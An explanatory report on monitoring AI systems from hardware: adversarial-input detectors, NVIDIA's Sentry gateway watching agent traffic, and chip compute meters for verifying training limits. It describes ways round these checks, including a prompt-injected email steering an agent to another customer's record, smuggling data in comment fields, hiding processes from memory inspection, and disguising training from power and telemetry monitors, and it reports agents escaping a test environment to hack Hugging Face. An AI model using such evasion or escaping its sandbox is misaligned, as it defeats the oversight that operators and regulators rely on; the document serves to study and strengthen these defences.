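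Finally, the two studies measured success differently. SAMURAI reports accuracy, presumably on an even mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs, while TERMon reports the detection rate at about 1% false positives. The table assumes that a statistic follows a bell curve and that an attack raises it by a fixed number of standard deviations. Its last column uses one of TERMon's upper limits, which only 0.0625% of ordinary images exceed.

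| Shift caused by the attack | Accuracy on an even mix | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection with one TERMon limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 84% | 37% | 11% |
| 4 standard deviations | 98% | 95% | 78% |

The same signal can thus give a respectable accuracy but a poor detection rate. But a signal strong enough for 98% accuracy should still give a high detection rate under the stricter test, unless many ordinary images also have extreme values. The choice of measure alone therefore probably doesn't explain a detection rate of 1.3%. The difference between the attacks seems the most likely main cause, although no experiment has isolated its effect.

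### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could separate these explanations by recording both sets of statistics on the same network and images. They would need ordinary, DeepFool, FGSM and PGD versions of each image, recorded in mixed order and without the throughput counter. All versions of an image would have to stay together in either the training set or the test set. They would then train one classifier per attack on each set of statistics, test every classifier on all three attacks, and compare the detection rates at 1% false positives with those of TERMon's range check.

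If TERMon's range check caught DeepFool but missed FGSM, the attack would be the main reason for the gap. If a classifier trained on FGSM could detect it from the eight features, TERMon lacked labelled examples. If the classifier succeeded only with SAMURAI's full set of counters, TERMon had too few features. High accuracy but low detection at 1% false positives would suggest that the choice of measure explains the gap.

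The comparison should also include a threshold on the gap between the top two class scores, which takes only a subtraction and a threshold check once the output is known. If this method did as well as TANTO on DeepFool images, TANTO would mostly be detecting uncertain outputs. It would probably also flag ordinary photographs on which the network's output is uncertain.

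## Nvidia Sentry: watching an AI agent's traffic from a separate chip

Sentry, the NVIDIA monitor introduced in the first section, reads the messages an AI agent exchanges with its model and with the outside world, rather than the model's activations. It also inspects the memory of the computer that runs the agent. NVIDIA announced Sentry on September 28, 2026 as part of its Open Agent Safety Platform, a set of tools for controlling agents, and described it in more detail on October 21. *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Sentry was prompted by incidents including one in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

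NVIDIA attributes such breakouts to a mix of tools, time and ambiguous instructions rather than any single new ability. In August, NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* had recommended keeping controls outside the agent because an agent that has to call a safety check itself can skip it.

### Where the parts run

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that calls it. The program sends the model the task and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model replies with text, which may include a request to use a tool, for example to look up a customer. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the task and updated record back to the model.

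In NVIDIA's design, the program runs on a general-purpose Vera processor, inside software called OpenShell. NVIDIA says OpenShell puts each agent in its own sandbox, a closed-off environment whose limits the agent cannot edit. The model runs elsewhere, and the program can reach it only through a BlueField-4, which is a data processing unit (DPU). NVIDIA defines a DPU as a single device that combines a processor, a fast network interface and special-purpose circuits. Data centres use DPUs to take networking, storage and security work off their main computers. Sentry runs on the DPU, so an intruder who takes over the Vera processor and OpenShell still has no direct access to Sentry.

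This position lets Sentry stop an agent simply by closing the route to the model, because the agent's program depends on the model for each next step. Scripts the agent has already started will keep running, but their network traffic has to pass through the same chip.

### One request, step by step

Suppose that a support agent wants to read a customer's record from a company database.

1. The agent's program encrypts the request with TLS, the usual protocol for web traffic, and sends it off. DOCA Tower, Sentry's gateway, ends the encrypted connection on the BlueField-4 and decrypts the message. Gateways of this kind work only if the agent's computer accepts their certificate in place of the real destination's, so the operator has to set that up beforehand.
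2. Tower reads the destination, the credentials, the operation and its details. NVIDIA built Tower on Envoy, an open-source program that relays network traffic.
3. Tower evaluates the request against rules for Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine that takes a set of facts and returns a decision. The facts can include what Sentry knows about the sender, such as the hash of the container (the packaged software) in which the agent runs.
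4. If the rules permit the request, Tower encrypts it again and forwards it. Otherwise it refuses. Replies come back through the same inspection.

The decryption and the rule engine appear in a summary that NVIDIA's own language model generated for the October post, which comes with a warning to verify the summary. Both features are standard in such gateways, however.

A rule for the support agent might be

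allow = (destination is the customer database) ∧ (sender is the support agent) ∧ (container hash is on the approved list) ∧ (operation is "read one record").

A request to delete the record fails the last condition, and a request to any other server fails the first. These checks don't depend on why the agent sent the request.

Decryption gives Tower every prompt, password and customer record in readable form, which makes it a valuable target. Tower also can't undo encoding that the agent applies itself. If a rule permits a free-text comment field, an agent could scramble a list of addresses and send it as a comment. The operator can limit the field's length or refuse text that looks random, but either restriction will also block some legitimate comments.

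### Reading the host's memory

Network traffic doesn't show which program sent a message. DOCA Argus identifies the program by reading the memory of the agent's computer from the BlueField-4. According to NVIDIA, it reports new processes (running programs) with their names and status, and SHA-256 hashes of the programs and the libraries they have loaded. It also reports *reverse shells*, connections that a computer opens to an attacker and then accepts commands through.

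Raw memory is a run of bytes, so an inspector needs a description of how the operating system arranges its records. Linux, for example, links the records of all processes in a chain. Suppose the record at address 1000 describes the agent's program and points to address 5200. The record there describes a command shell and points to address 7400. An inspector that has the first address and the layout of a record can follow the chain and list every process without querying the operating system.

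Only the inspector is on the separate chip. The records it reads are in memory that an intruder with full control of the host can rewrite. If the intruder changes the first pointer from 5200 to 7400, the shell drops out of the chain but keeps running, because the system schedules processes from other lists. An inspector can detect this by comparing several lists, though it has to read more memory. The TERMon prototype had a similar weakness, since an intruder on its main processor could feed false numbers to an intact circuit.

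An inspector can also miss short-lived programs. If it reads the process list every 100 milliseconds, it catches a program that runs for 20 milliseconds only one time in five. NVIDIA has described Argus as invisible to attackers and as having zero overhead. The overhead cannot literally be zero, because reading memory always uses some memory bandwidth, but it may be too small to matter.

According to Lockwood's *Vera BlueField-4 STX*, Argus reports to an external security system, while two related tools, one intercepting network traffic and the other file traffic, can refuse requests themselves. When Argus detects a suspicious process, it therefore raises an alarm, and something else has to act on it.

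### What "in silicon" means

Most of Sentry is software, although NVIDIA's phrase "in-silicon enforcement" suggests a fixed circuit like the comparators in TERMon. NVIDIA calls Sentry "a security software framework" and describes the BlueField-4 as a Grace processor, which is a general-purpose chip, joined to ConnectX-9 networking hardware. Security services run in containers on the BlueField-4, much as they would on any server.

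Circuits handle the work that is simple and has to be fast. In *Data protection becomes the foremost strategic priority*, WWT, a company that installs such systems, says that for network rules, ordinary switching software makes the decisions and hardware handles the data. The software might set a rule to drop all traffic from one agent and write it into a table on the chip. The circuits then check every packet against the table at full speed. This works for addresses, which are at a known place in the packet. For a rule about the content of an encrypted request, Tower has to decrypt and parse the request first.

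The main benefit of the separate chip is isolation, as with the malware detector that the 2013 paper proposed running beneath the system software. The monitor can still have bugs: Tower has to parse text that the agent wrote, and a mistake in the parser could give a hostile agent a way in. In 2025 the security company Wiz found a critical flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit that could let a program escape its container (Kerravala, 2026, *Nvidia built the AI factory*). Such a flaw is a good argument for a second barrier outside the host, but that barrier also needs testing.

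### Exact checks and a trained judgment

Sentry combines signals of very different kinds.

| Signal | How Sentry can check it | What remains open after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Compare it with a list | What the recipient does with the message |
| Identity | Verify a key or token | Whether someone stole the key |
| Program hash | Compare it with an approved hash | What the program was told to do |
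| Policy match | Evaluate a rule on the request's fields | Whether the rule forbids the right things |
| Behavioral drift | Let a trained model classify the communication | Whether the classification is correct |

The checks in the first four rows have definite answers. Two engineers given the same request and the same list will agree on whether the destination is listed, and a false alarm can only come from a wrong list, a wrong rule or a faulty program.

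Even an exact hash check may not establish what code an agent is running. Agents often write short scripts in Python and run them. The running program is then the Python interpreter, whose hash is the same whether the script sorts a list of invoices or deletes it. An operator can also hash approved scripts, but not ones the agent has yet to write. The hash is most informative for the fixed parts of the system, such as the agent's container and libraries.

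"Behavioral drift" has no such definition. Abinaya (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* that NVIDIA uses "agent drift" for an agent's departure from its operator's original instructions. The causes it lists are ambiguous prompts, policy restrictions, bugs, missing tools and long-running tasks. To recognise drift, a monitor has to work out what the instructions meant and whether the agent's latest step serves them, and people may well disagree about both. For example, if an agent is asked to "clean up the project folder" and deletes old backups, some people might call that drift and others obedience.

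If policy restrictions can cause drift, as the list of causes suggests, a refusal from Tower may lead an agent to look for another route to its goal. The operator should expect some agents to test the boundary after every refusal. Repeated refusals are therefore a useful signal, and the operator can count them exactly, but a high count could come from a bug just as well as from an attempt to break out.

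Sentry's classifiers can work inline, so that a request waits for the verdict, or out of band, on a copy of the traffic while the original continues. Inline classification can prevent an action but slows every request, while out-of-band classification causes no delay but may return its verdict after the action. Faster hardware shortens the time to a verdict. On December 1, NVIDIA announced that security companies including CrowdStrike and Cisco had run their models for agent safety and security up to 20 times as fast on its Groq 3 LPX system as on existing systems. At that maximum speedup, a 400-millisecond check would take 20 milliseconds, but its verdict would be no more accurate.

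### Two requests with different purposes

Suppose customer 4471 asks the support agent when a parcel will arrive. The agent looks up the customer's record (request A). Another email in its inbox contains a stranger's hidden instructions to collect customers' home addresses. The agent follows these instructions and looks up customer 8020 (request B).

| | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Customer database | Customer database |
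| Credentials | Support agent's token | Support agent's token |
| Container hash | Approved | Approved |
| Format | Read one record | Read one record |
| Customer number | 4471 | 8020 |
| Purpose | Answer a question | Collect addresses for a stranger |

The rule above permits both requests. A better rule would also require the customer number to match the ticket the agent is working on, which would stop request B. This rule expresses part of the request's purpose as a field that a gateway can compare.

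But if the stranger wants the address of customer 4471, requests A and B can be identical, byte for byte. Any check that reads only the request must then return the same result for both, whether it uses a list, a rule or the best possible classifier. A monitor can tell them apart only with information from before or after the request.

Sentry does have some of that information. Tower sits between the agent and its model, so a classifier could flag the email with the hidden instructions as it passes through. Later, the agent has to send the address somewhere, and a rule that permits replies only to the customer on the ticket would block that. The rule works even if the classifier misses the email, but not if the stranger controls the customer's mailbox.

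Misuse is harder to detect if nothing in the traffic reveals the agent's purpose. One of the platform's five principles links an agent's authority to how visible its reasoning is, and written reasoning could be evidence of the agent's aims. But a model may not write down everything that affects its choice. An agent that plans to misuse an address next week, but never mentions the plan, sends the same messages today as an honest agent.

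### What "designed intent" would require

In its October post, NVIDIA says Sentry "validates that an agent operates according to its designed intent" and within defined operational boundaries. The claim about boundaries is plausible, because Sentry can check each request against them if the operator has defined them as lists and rules and all traffic passes through Tower.

The first half of the claim depends on what "designed intent" means. On a modest reading, it means the approved configuration of container, libraries, tools and destinations. Engineers do sometimes use "intent" for a configuration declared in advance, and Sentry's exact checks support the claim fairly well in that sense. But an agent that passes these checks may still read customer 4471's address for the stranger, so passing doesn't show what the agent is trying to do.

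Most people would probably take the sentence in its stronger sense, that Sentry confirms the agent is pursuing the purpose it was built for. To support this, NVIDIA would need recorded agent sessions that people had judged as faithful to the instructions or not, without seeing Sentry's verdicts. It would also be useful to know how often the judges agreed, because no classifier can be more reliable than the labels that define success. Many of the unfaithful sessions would have to obey every exact rule, like request B with the right customer number, because otherwise the test would measure the lists again.

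NVIDIA would then have to publish the detection rate at a stated false-positive rate, on agents and tasks absent from the classifiers' training data. The test should include agents instructed to avoid detection. It should also compare Sentry with the exact rules alone, to show how much the classifiers add. A good result would be evidence about the kinds of session tested, but it would not show what any single agent intended.

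### Speed, detection and false alarms

As of early December 2026, no one outside NVIDIA has published a test of Sentry. NVIDIA has published figures on speed, but no detection or false-positive rates for behavioral drift.

| Published figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine within milliseconds | NVIDIA | Time to contain a threat |
| Up to 1,000 times faster detection | NVIDIA | Speed against software-only monitoring without an agent on the host |
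| Up to 800 gigabits per second | NVIDIA | Network policy enforcement |
| 13.6 gigabits per second on one core | Tetrate | Envoy on the older BlueField-3, not Sentry |

The NVIDIA claim of 1,000-fold faster detection is hard to interpret without the times behind it. It could mean one millisecond instead of one second, or four seconds instead of more than an hour. ("Agent" in that row is security jargon for a monitoring program installed on the host, and has nothing to do with AI agents.)

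A response within milliseconds is fast for a security team, but a link running at 800 gigabits per second carries 500 megabytes in five milliseconds. A rule that blocks the first forbidden packet lets none of this through, whereas a quarantine begins only after the threat is detected. Rules are therefore better suited to preventing whatever must never happen, and quarantine to handling the rest.

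Sentry probably cannot inspect everything at 800 gigabits per second, because Tower has to decrypt and parse each message in software. The nearest measurement is in *Doubling Envoy Throughput on NVIDIA BlueField*, from Tetrate, a company that sells Envoy-based products. One BlueField-3 core relayed 6.6 gigabits per second when it did its own encryption, and 13.6 when dedicated circuits did the encryption. At the higher rate, filling an 800-gigabit link would take about 59 cores.

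Agents rarely need such speeds, since their messages to a model are mostly text. A conversation of 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) is roughly 400 kilobytes, which one core could relay in about a quarter of a millisecond at Tetrate's rate. This estimate excludes the time to set up connections and evaluate rules, and Tetrate measured 5-megabyte messages, which are easier to relay efficiently than many small ones. Even so, the relay itself is unlikely to slow an agent down, though a trained classifier in the path might.

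The bigger gap in the evidence concerns false alarms. If drift is rare, most alarms will be false even at a low false-positive rate, as with SAMURAI. A false alarm from Sentry can also stop an agent's work, and because Sentry acts in milliseconds, nobody has time to check the alarm first. Suppose, for illustration, that each of a company's agents sends 500 requests a day. If the false-positive rate were 1% and each alarm led to a quarantine, Sentry would needlessly interrupt every agent about five times a day.

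The companies that NVIDIA named as users in December, such as IBM and Palantir, have adopted OpenShell, which also runs without Sentry, so the list doesn't show that any of them use Sentry. In June, before Sentry's launch, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) advised operators to keep their substitute protections until the link between Argus and CrowdStrike's alarm system had passed validation in production.

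### The case for a narrow rule outside the host

The design is still useful. A laboratory might test agents on hacking tasks and want them to reach only the model, the practice targets and a server for results. It can give the BlueField-4 a list of those three kinds of destination. The chip applies the list to every packet that leaves the machine, even if an agent breaks out of its sandbox, gains full control of the host and switches off every monitor there. This keeps the agent off other people's computers whether it misunderstood its task, obeyed a stranger's email or wanted to cheat on the test, so the laboratory doesn't have to work out which of these happened.

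A rule like this might have stopped agents on their way to Hugging Face, depending on which routes were open to them. If the list of permitted servers includes one that forwards requests, such as a server that downloads software packages from the internet, an agent may be able to reach other systems through it. The gateway would detect only permitted traffic to a permitted server. Operators therefore have to do the tedious work of examining what each permitted server can do, since no chip does it for them.

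The rule also depends on the BlueField-4 being on the only path the traffic can take. WWT points out that traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between processors, does not pass through it, and neither does some of the traffic over InfiniBand, a type of fast network. NVIDIA's reference design keeps agents and models apart so that their messages have to pass through the BlueField-4, but a customer who runs both in one machine could let messages bypass it without noticing. An agent with a small model on its own processor wouldn't need to contact the large one, although it would still need the network to affect anything outside.

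An inspector can test all of these conditions by deliberately taking over the host, trying every network connection, sending forbidden requests and counting how many get through. She can then disable OpenShell and repeat the test to see whether the outer barrier holds by itself. She doesn't have to judge the agent's purpose, and a single forbidden packet getting through would show a fault.

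## Compute meters on AI chips: counting operations to verify rules

Some AI rules depend on how much computation goes into a model, measured in operations. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and policy documents often call it a FLOP (floating-point operation). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The United States required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations from October 2023 until January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators in both places relied on the developers' own figures and had no independent way to check them. A compute meter would make the chips report how many operations they performed.

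### What a total can show

Suppose that one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Ten thousand such chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸, so reaching the American threshold takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 289 days.

With 100,000 chips it takes 29 days. A regulator therefore can't judge the total from the size of the data centre or the length of a project alone, and has to add up the readings of all the chips. In the first case, each reading would be 10²² operations.

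The sum doesn't reveal what the chips were doing. A language model needs about two operations per weight to process one token, and training takes about three times as many, because the program also has to calculate how each weight should change. For a model with 200 billion weights, that is 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token in use and 1.2 × 10¹² in training. Each of the following would bring the meters to 10²⁶:

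- one training run on 83 trillion tokens
- a thousand unrelated training runs of 10²³ operations each, by different customers
- 250 trillion tokens of answers for users, with no training at all.

An operator can also split one large run so that no single account looks suspicious. Ansari cites a calculation that the 5.8 × 10²³ operations used to train BLOOM, an open language model, could have passed as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

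Rules on AI may concern how much computation is done, which code runs, or what the work is for, and each kind of rule needs different evidence.

| Question | Possible evidence | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much computation? | Chip meters, power readings | 10²⁶ operations |
| Which code and model? | Signed hashes of programs and weights | An approved training program |
| For what purpose? | Documents, interviews, tests of the finished model | A medical assistant |

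An approved training program could run for 10²⁶ operations and produce a tool for cyberattacks instead of a medical assistant, depending on the data.

### Three designs for a meter

Ansari compares three ways to build a meter into AI chips. In one, which James Petrie proposed, thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip. Each block controls a piece of essential logic and has an allowance that counts down as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block switches that logic off until it receives a new, validly signed licence. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. The many blocks provide redundancy, but no single tamper-proof boundary protects them. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against voltage disturbances and other physical attacks.

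*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), which puts the AI chip, its memory and a separate *guarantee processor* inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can read all the data and instructions that pass in either direction. It could use the instructions to count operations. For example, a command to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices would count as 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations.

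Guarantee processors in different enclosures would exchange signed messages and combine their counts. They could then certify that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number. If someone broke into the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the secret keys and could blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. The owner, a regulator or a group of states could set the guarantee processor to block forbidden work instead of only reporting it.

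The cheapest option is to use existing counters. The H100 can count operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. But Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers this the weakest design against a dishonest operator. He suggests using these counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements.

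None of this is close to deployment. Ansari rates on-chip metering as technically plausible but without a working prototype, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four years for the chips to spread. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a similar total of 3.7 to 7.9 years, with one to four years to build the circuits into the leading chips and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to lose their importance. Petrie and Aarne aimed to be ready by 2027. Even if a manufacturer had begun when they published in April 2025, the integrated version would have displaced older chips between about the end of 2028 and early 2033.

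Petrie and Aarne therefore also consider retrofitting, in which an engineer could replace an accelerator's network controller with one that contains a guarantee processor. This would be faster to deploy, but an attacker could more easily separate the new controller from the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

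### How a chip signs its reading

A meter reading is useful to a regulator only if the operator cannot change it on the way. Attestation deals with this problem in five steps:

1. The manufacturer burns a secret key into each chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, a process called secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, and the chip records a hash of what it loads.
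3. The inspector sends a *nonce*, a random number that she has never used before.
4. A protected part of the chip writes a report with the nonce, the hash and the meter reading, and signs it with the secret key.
5. The inspector checks the signature with the public key, looks for her nonce and compares the hash with a list of approved firmware.

Suppose the report contains the right nonce, an approved hash and a reading of 3.1 × 10²¹ operations for the past quarter, which is what the chip in the example would perform in 90 days. If the operator changes a single digit, the signature no longer matches. If the operator sends an old report with a lower reading, the nonce is wrong.

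The signature proves only that something with access to the chip's key signed these numbers after the inspector chose the nonce. To conclude that the chip performed 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, she must also assume that the key never left the chip, that secure boot worked and that the meter counted correctly. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on secure boot, in which someone disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature, so that the check passes by mistake and the chip runs unapproved firmware. If that firmware can use the key, it may produce a valid signature for a false reading. Ansari notes that researchers repeatedly broke SGX, Intel's technology for protected computing, although Intel had designed it to resist a hostile owner.

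A correct hash identifies the program, but not the data it trains on or how people will use the result. A signature also gives no information about other chips. If an operator owns 12,000 chips and declares 10,000, all 10,000 reports can be genuine while the other 2,000 chips train in secret.

Large training runs are also harder to verify because they use thousands of chips, and the verifier needs to know which chips' reports belong together. Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Nvidia's protected computing on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that the next generation would.

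### Estimating operations from power

A regulator who doesn't trust the chip could put her own meter on its power supply. Every operation uses energy, so

energy used = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead,

where the overhead includes the power that the chip draws when idle. To work backwards from the energy to the number of operations, she needs to know the energy per operation, and the operator can vary it.

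*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy used per operation on Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, and found a range of 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The number format made the largest difference, a factor of 13.5 between 32-bit floating point and 8-bit whole numbers. The data changed the energy by a factor of about 1.9, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying numbers chosen to flip many bits. Clock speed should add a factor of about 1.5 through its effect on the voltage, but this figure comes from general chip physics because the researchers could not control the clock.

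Even if the regulator knows that all the work used 16-bit floating point, the range is 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. For A100s that are always busy, 10²⁶ operations would then use between 31 and 61 gigawatt-hours. A reading of 61 gigawatt-hours could come from an operator who stopped at the limit or from one who performed twice as many operations.

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much work an operator could hide beside declared 16-bit work. They express it as a share β of the operations that the machine could perform in that format over the whole period. If the declared work takes up a share *h* of the machine's capacity, the energy reading limits the hidden work to

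β ≤ *h* × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26.

The difference in brackets is the uncertainty about the declared work, 0.51 picojoules is the least energy a hidden operation can use, and 0.26 comes from the uncertain overhead. The hidden work must also fit into the remaining time. Since an A100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, β can be at most 2(1 − *h*). The two limits meet at *h* = 0.42, where β is 1.16. A power meter could therefore miss more operations than the machine could perform if it spent all its time on 16-bit work.

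Real schedules may never reach this worst case, and the hidden operations that use the least energy multiply zeros, which is useless. In a practical test, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs that used the same energy. One job hid no work and used data that take a lot of energy to multiply. The other performed the same number of declared operations on data that take less energy, and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. This hidden work took up to 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

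The regulator can narrow the range by repeating the declared work on her own hardware, which lowers the worst case for β to 0.34. If the hidden work also resembles a real language model and the chip is never left cold, β falls to 0.059. But the repetition helps only if she knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, and she has no deployable way to learn it. Without the clock speed, β stays at about 1.

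A small β can matter across many chips. If β were 0.059 for each of 100,000 chips, it would leave room for the work of 5,900 chips. At the rate in the first example, those chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 16 months. Kimpson and colleagues give no bound for a whole facility, where the operator can also choose how to divide the work among the chips.

### Operations executed and operations needed

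Even an exact count of operations may differ from the number a rule refers to. Developers usually calculate training compute from the size of the model and its data, at six operations per weight per token, but the chips often perform more. To save memory, many training programs discard activations and recalculate them later, which can add as many as two operations per weight per token. A run calculated at 10²⁶ operations could then measure as much as 1.33 × 10²⁶ on the meter. Repeating steps after a crash, or duplicating them to detect silent data corruption, raises the reading further.

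*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists clock cycles as one quantity a chip could count, but this cruder meter would widen the gap because chips spend many cycles waiting for data. If the chip in the example could perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed, a regulator who assumed full speed in every cycle would calculate 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations instead of 10²⁶. Power readings follow executed operations, including repeated ones. The developer and the regulator could both measure correctly and still disagree about whether the run broke the limit, so the rule has to define what is counted and how.

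### Telling training from inference

Many proposed agreements would limit training but allow inference, the use of finished models. Both add to the same meter, so researchers have looked for other signals that separate them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* relies on nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic to the host computer. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used an external current probe, as Gargiulo and Kulp had done. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the power draw that a meter on a whole building would measure.

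| Study | Test conditions | Main result | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | Nine chip models, one reading per second | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives | 43–87% detection of the hardest disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200, 17 language models | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detection of one disguise |
| Kimpson | One H200, one small model | At least 99.9% of training detected | 0% with a faulty reference recording |
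| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% detection at 1% false positives | 27% of five-minute periods under the best disguise |

If 10,000 chips did nothing but inference, the telemetry classifier would wrongly flag about 300 of them at any time. It worked well on new hardware when trained on varied examples. After training on eight chip models, it was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth. Classifiers trained on a single consumer graphics card were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips.

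Deliberate disguises were harder to detect. In one, the operator consulted a copy of the classifier while training, continued as long as it put the probability of training below 30%, and switched to other work when the probability rose. Disguises of this kind evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. After the classifier had learned from similar disguises, it detected a new one 43 to 87% of the time, as shown in the table.

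Gargiulo and Kulp found diluted LoRA the hardest to detect. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, and in the diluted version the operator hides this training among ordinary inference. Training can still be recognized by the *optimizer update*, when the program writes the new weights. The chip then mostly waits for memory, and its power drops briefly. A rule based specifically on this drop raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises in this study also reduced the operator's training speed by 28 to 69%.

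Kimpson's monitor learns what permitted work looks like from a reference recording and raises an alarm at anything else, so it does not need examples of training. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Its weakness is its reliance on the recording. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so an inspector would notice the mistake at once. But an operator who trains during the recording can make the monitor miss later training, with no warning sign. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of training.

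A power meter at the entrance to a data centre can't measure individual chips, but the power use of a large training run follows a regular pattern. It rises and falls about once a second as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. In the simulation, two readings per second were enough to detect this pattern. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step and hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the detector still caught 87% of the disguised runs over a full day. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the computation a model needed to learn equally well by 93%.

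Other work, such as inference on large batches of documents, can have the same rhythm. An operator could also install batteries that charge and discharge with each step, so that the meter outside records a steady load. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the batteries and the chips. They have not yet tested the method on a real data centre.

### When training consists mostly of generated text

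In reinforcement learning, a common way to improve language models, the model writes many answers through inference, a program grades them, and training makes the good ones more likely. Suppose the model writes ten answers of equal length to each problem and trains on the best one. Per weight and token position, inference takes 10 × 2 = 20 operations and training takes 6, so 77% of the operations are inference. Inference probably takes an even larger share of the time, because the chip must read the weights again for every new token, which often leaves its multipliers idle.

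The experiments with current probes avoided this situation. Every training recording that Gargiulo and Kulp used contained at least one complete optimizer update, and Kimpson excluded windows with only part of a training step from the detection rates. If an update takes two seconds and happens every five minutes, only about 1% of five-second windows contain a complete one. A classifier would label nearly all the others as inference and would be right about what the chip was doing at the time.

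The closest test comes from the telemetry study, which disguised training by mixing it with 2 to 20 times as much inference or by updating a model while it was in use. A classifier trained only on ordinary workloads detected 52 to 60% of these cases. After it was also trained on other disguises, it detected 87 to 100%. These results are encouraging, but honest developers now train models in ways similar to these disguises.

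Watching a chip for longer helps, because a single clear weight update in an hour shows that the chip is training something. Longer monitoring doesn't help if the operator generates the answers on one group of chips and updates the weights on another. The generating chips then perform only inference, and their power draw is the same whether the answers go to customers or into the next model. To tell which, an inspector would have to follow the data between the two groups.

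Ansari adds that the distinction may matter less for safety than it used to. A finished model can become more capable when given more computing time for each answer, and that computation doesn't count towards a limit on training.

### Evidence for regulators and treaty partners

Supporters of metering argue that it is less intrusive than other inspections. Power and temperature readings contain no code, training data or weights, and a FlexHEG report could be limited to whether a total is below the threshold. However, Gargiulo and Kulp mention experiments in which attackers recovered a network's structure and weights from such physical signals, so a company might reasonably object to a rival state using a fast probe. A meter that takes two readings per second should reveal much less.

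Ansari distinguishes between companies and states that might tamper with chips. Companies that want to avoid paperwork will mostly attack software, and signed firmware can stop many of them. A state can open a chip and rewire it with an ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips is implausible. Corrupting the design or the factory would be easier and would affect every chip at once. Ansari therefore aims for something like the seals that nuclear inspectors use, which show that someone broke in but cannot keep anyone out. Petrie and Aarne agree that visible traces of tampering are enough for checking past work. For a promise about future work, they want an enclosure that disables the chip before an intruder can use it.

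Who gets the power to disable other people's chips is a political question that better engineering won't settle. Advanced chips come from very few countries, and governments that import them may refuse hardware that another state could switch off. Petrie and colleagues propose that changes to the rules could require a quorum of states, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

The most basic criticism is that the number of operations is a poor measure of danger. Developers need less computation every year to achieve the same abilities. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it, which may be enough to add a dangerous skill. A developer can also train a large model, never release it and use its answers to train a smaller one below the threshold. A meter would count the work on the large model, but a rule that applies only to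 released models would not cover it. Training over ordinary internet connections is another concern, since start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights that way. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, support verification but concede that proving a model stayed under a limit on operations doesn't show that the limit reduces the risk.

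They propose combining metering with other evidence. Suppose a state declares 6 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 4 × 10²⁵ for inference. Inspectors would first compare the total with the meter readings. They would then repeat randomly chosen parts of the training on a computer that both sides trust and check that the resulting weights match. If the rule concerns what a model can do, they would also test the finished model. Most of this technology still needs development, but Ansari rates cloud companies' billing records, electricity meters for whole facilities and visits by inspectors as usable today.

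None of these checks covers a data centre that the state has kept secret. A register of chips would help if 500 stopped reporting, because inspectors would know which ones to look for. For chips that never appeared on the register, Baker and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

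## Activation probes: reading deception or misuse from internal signals

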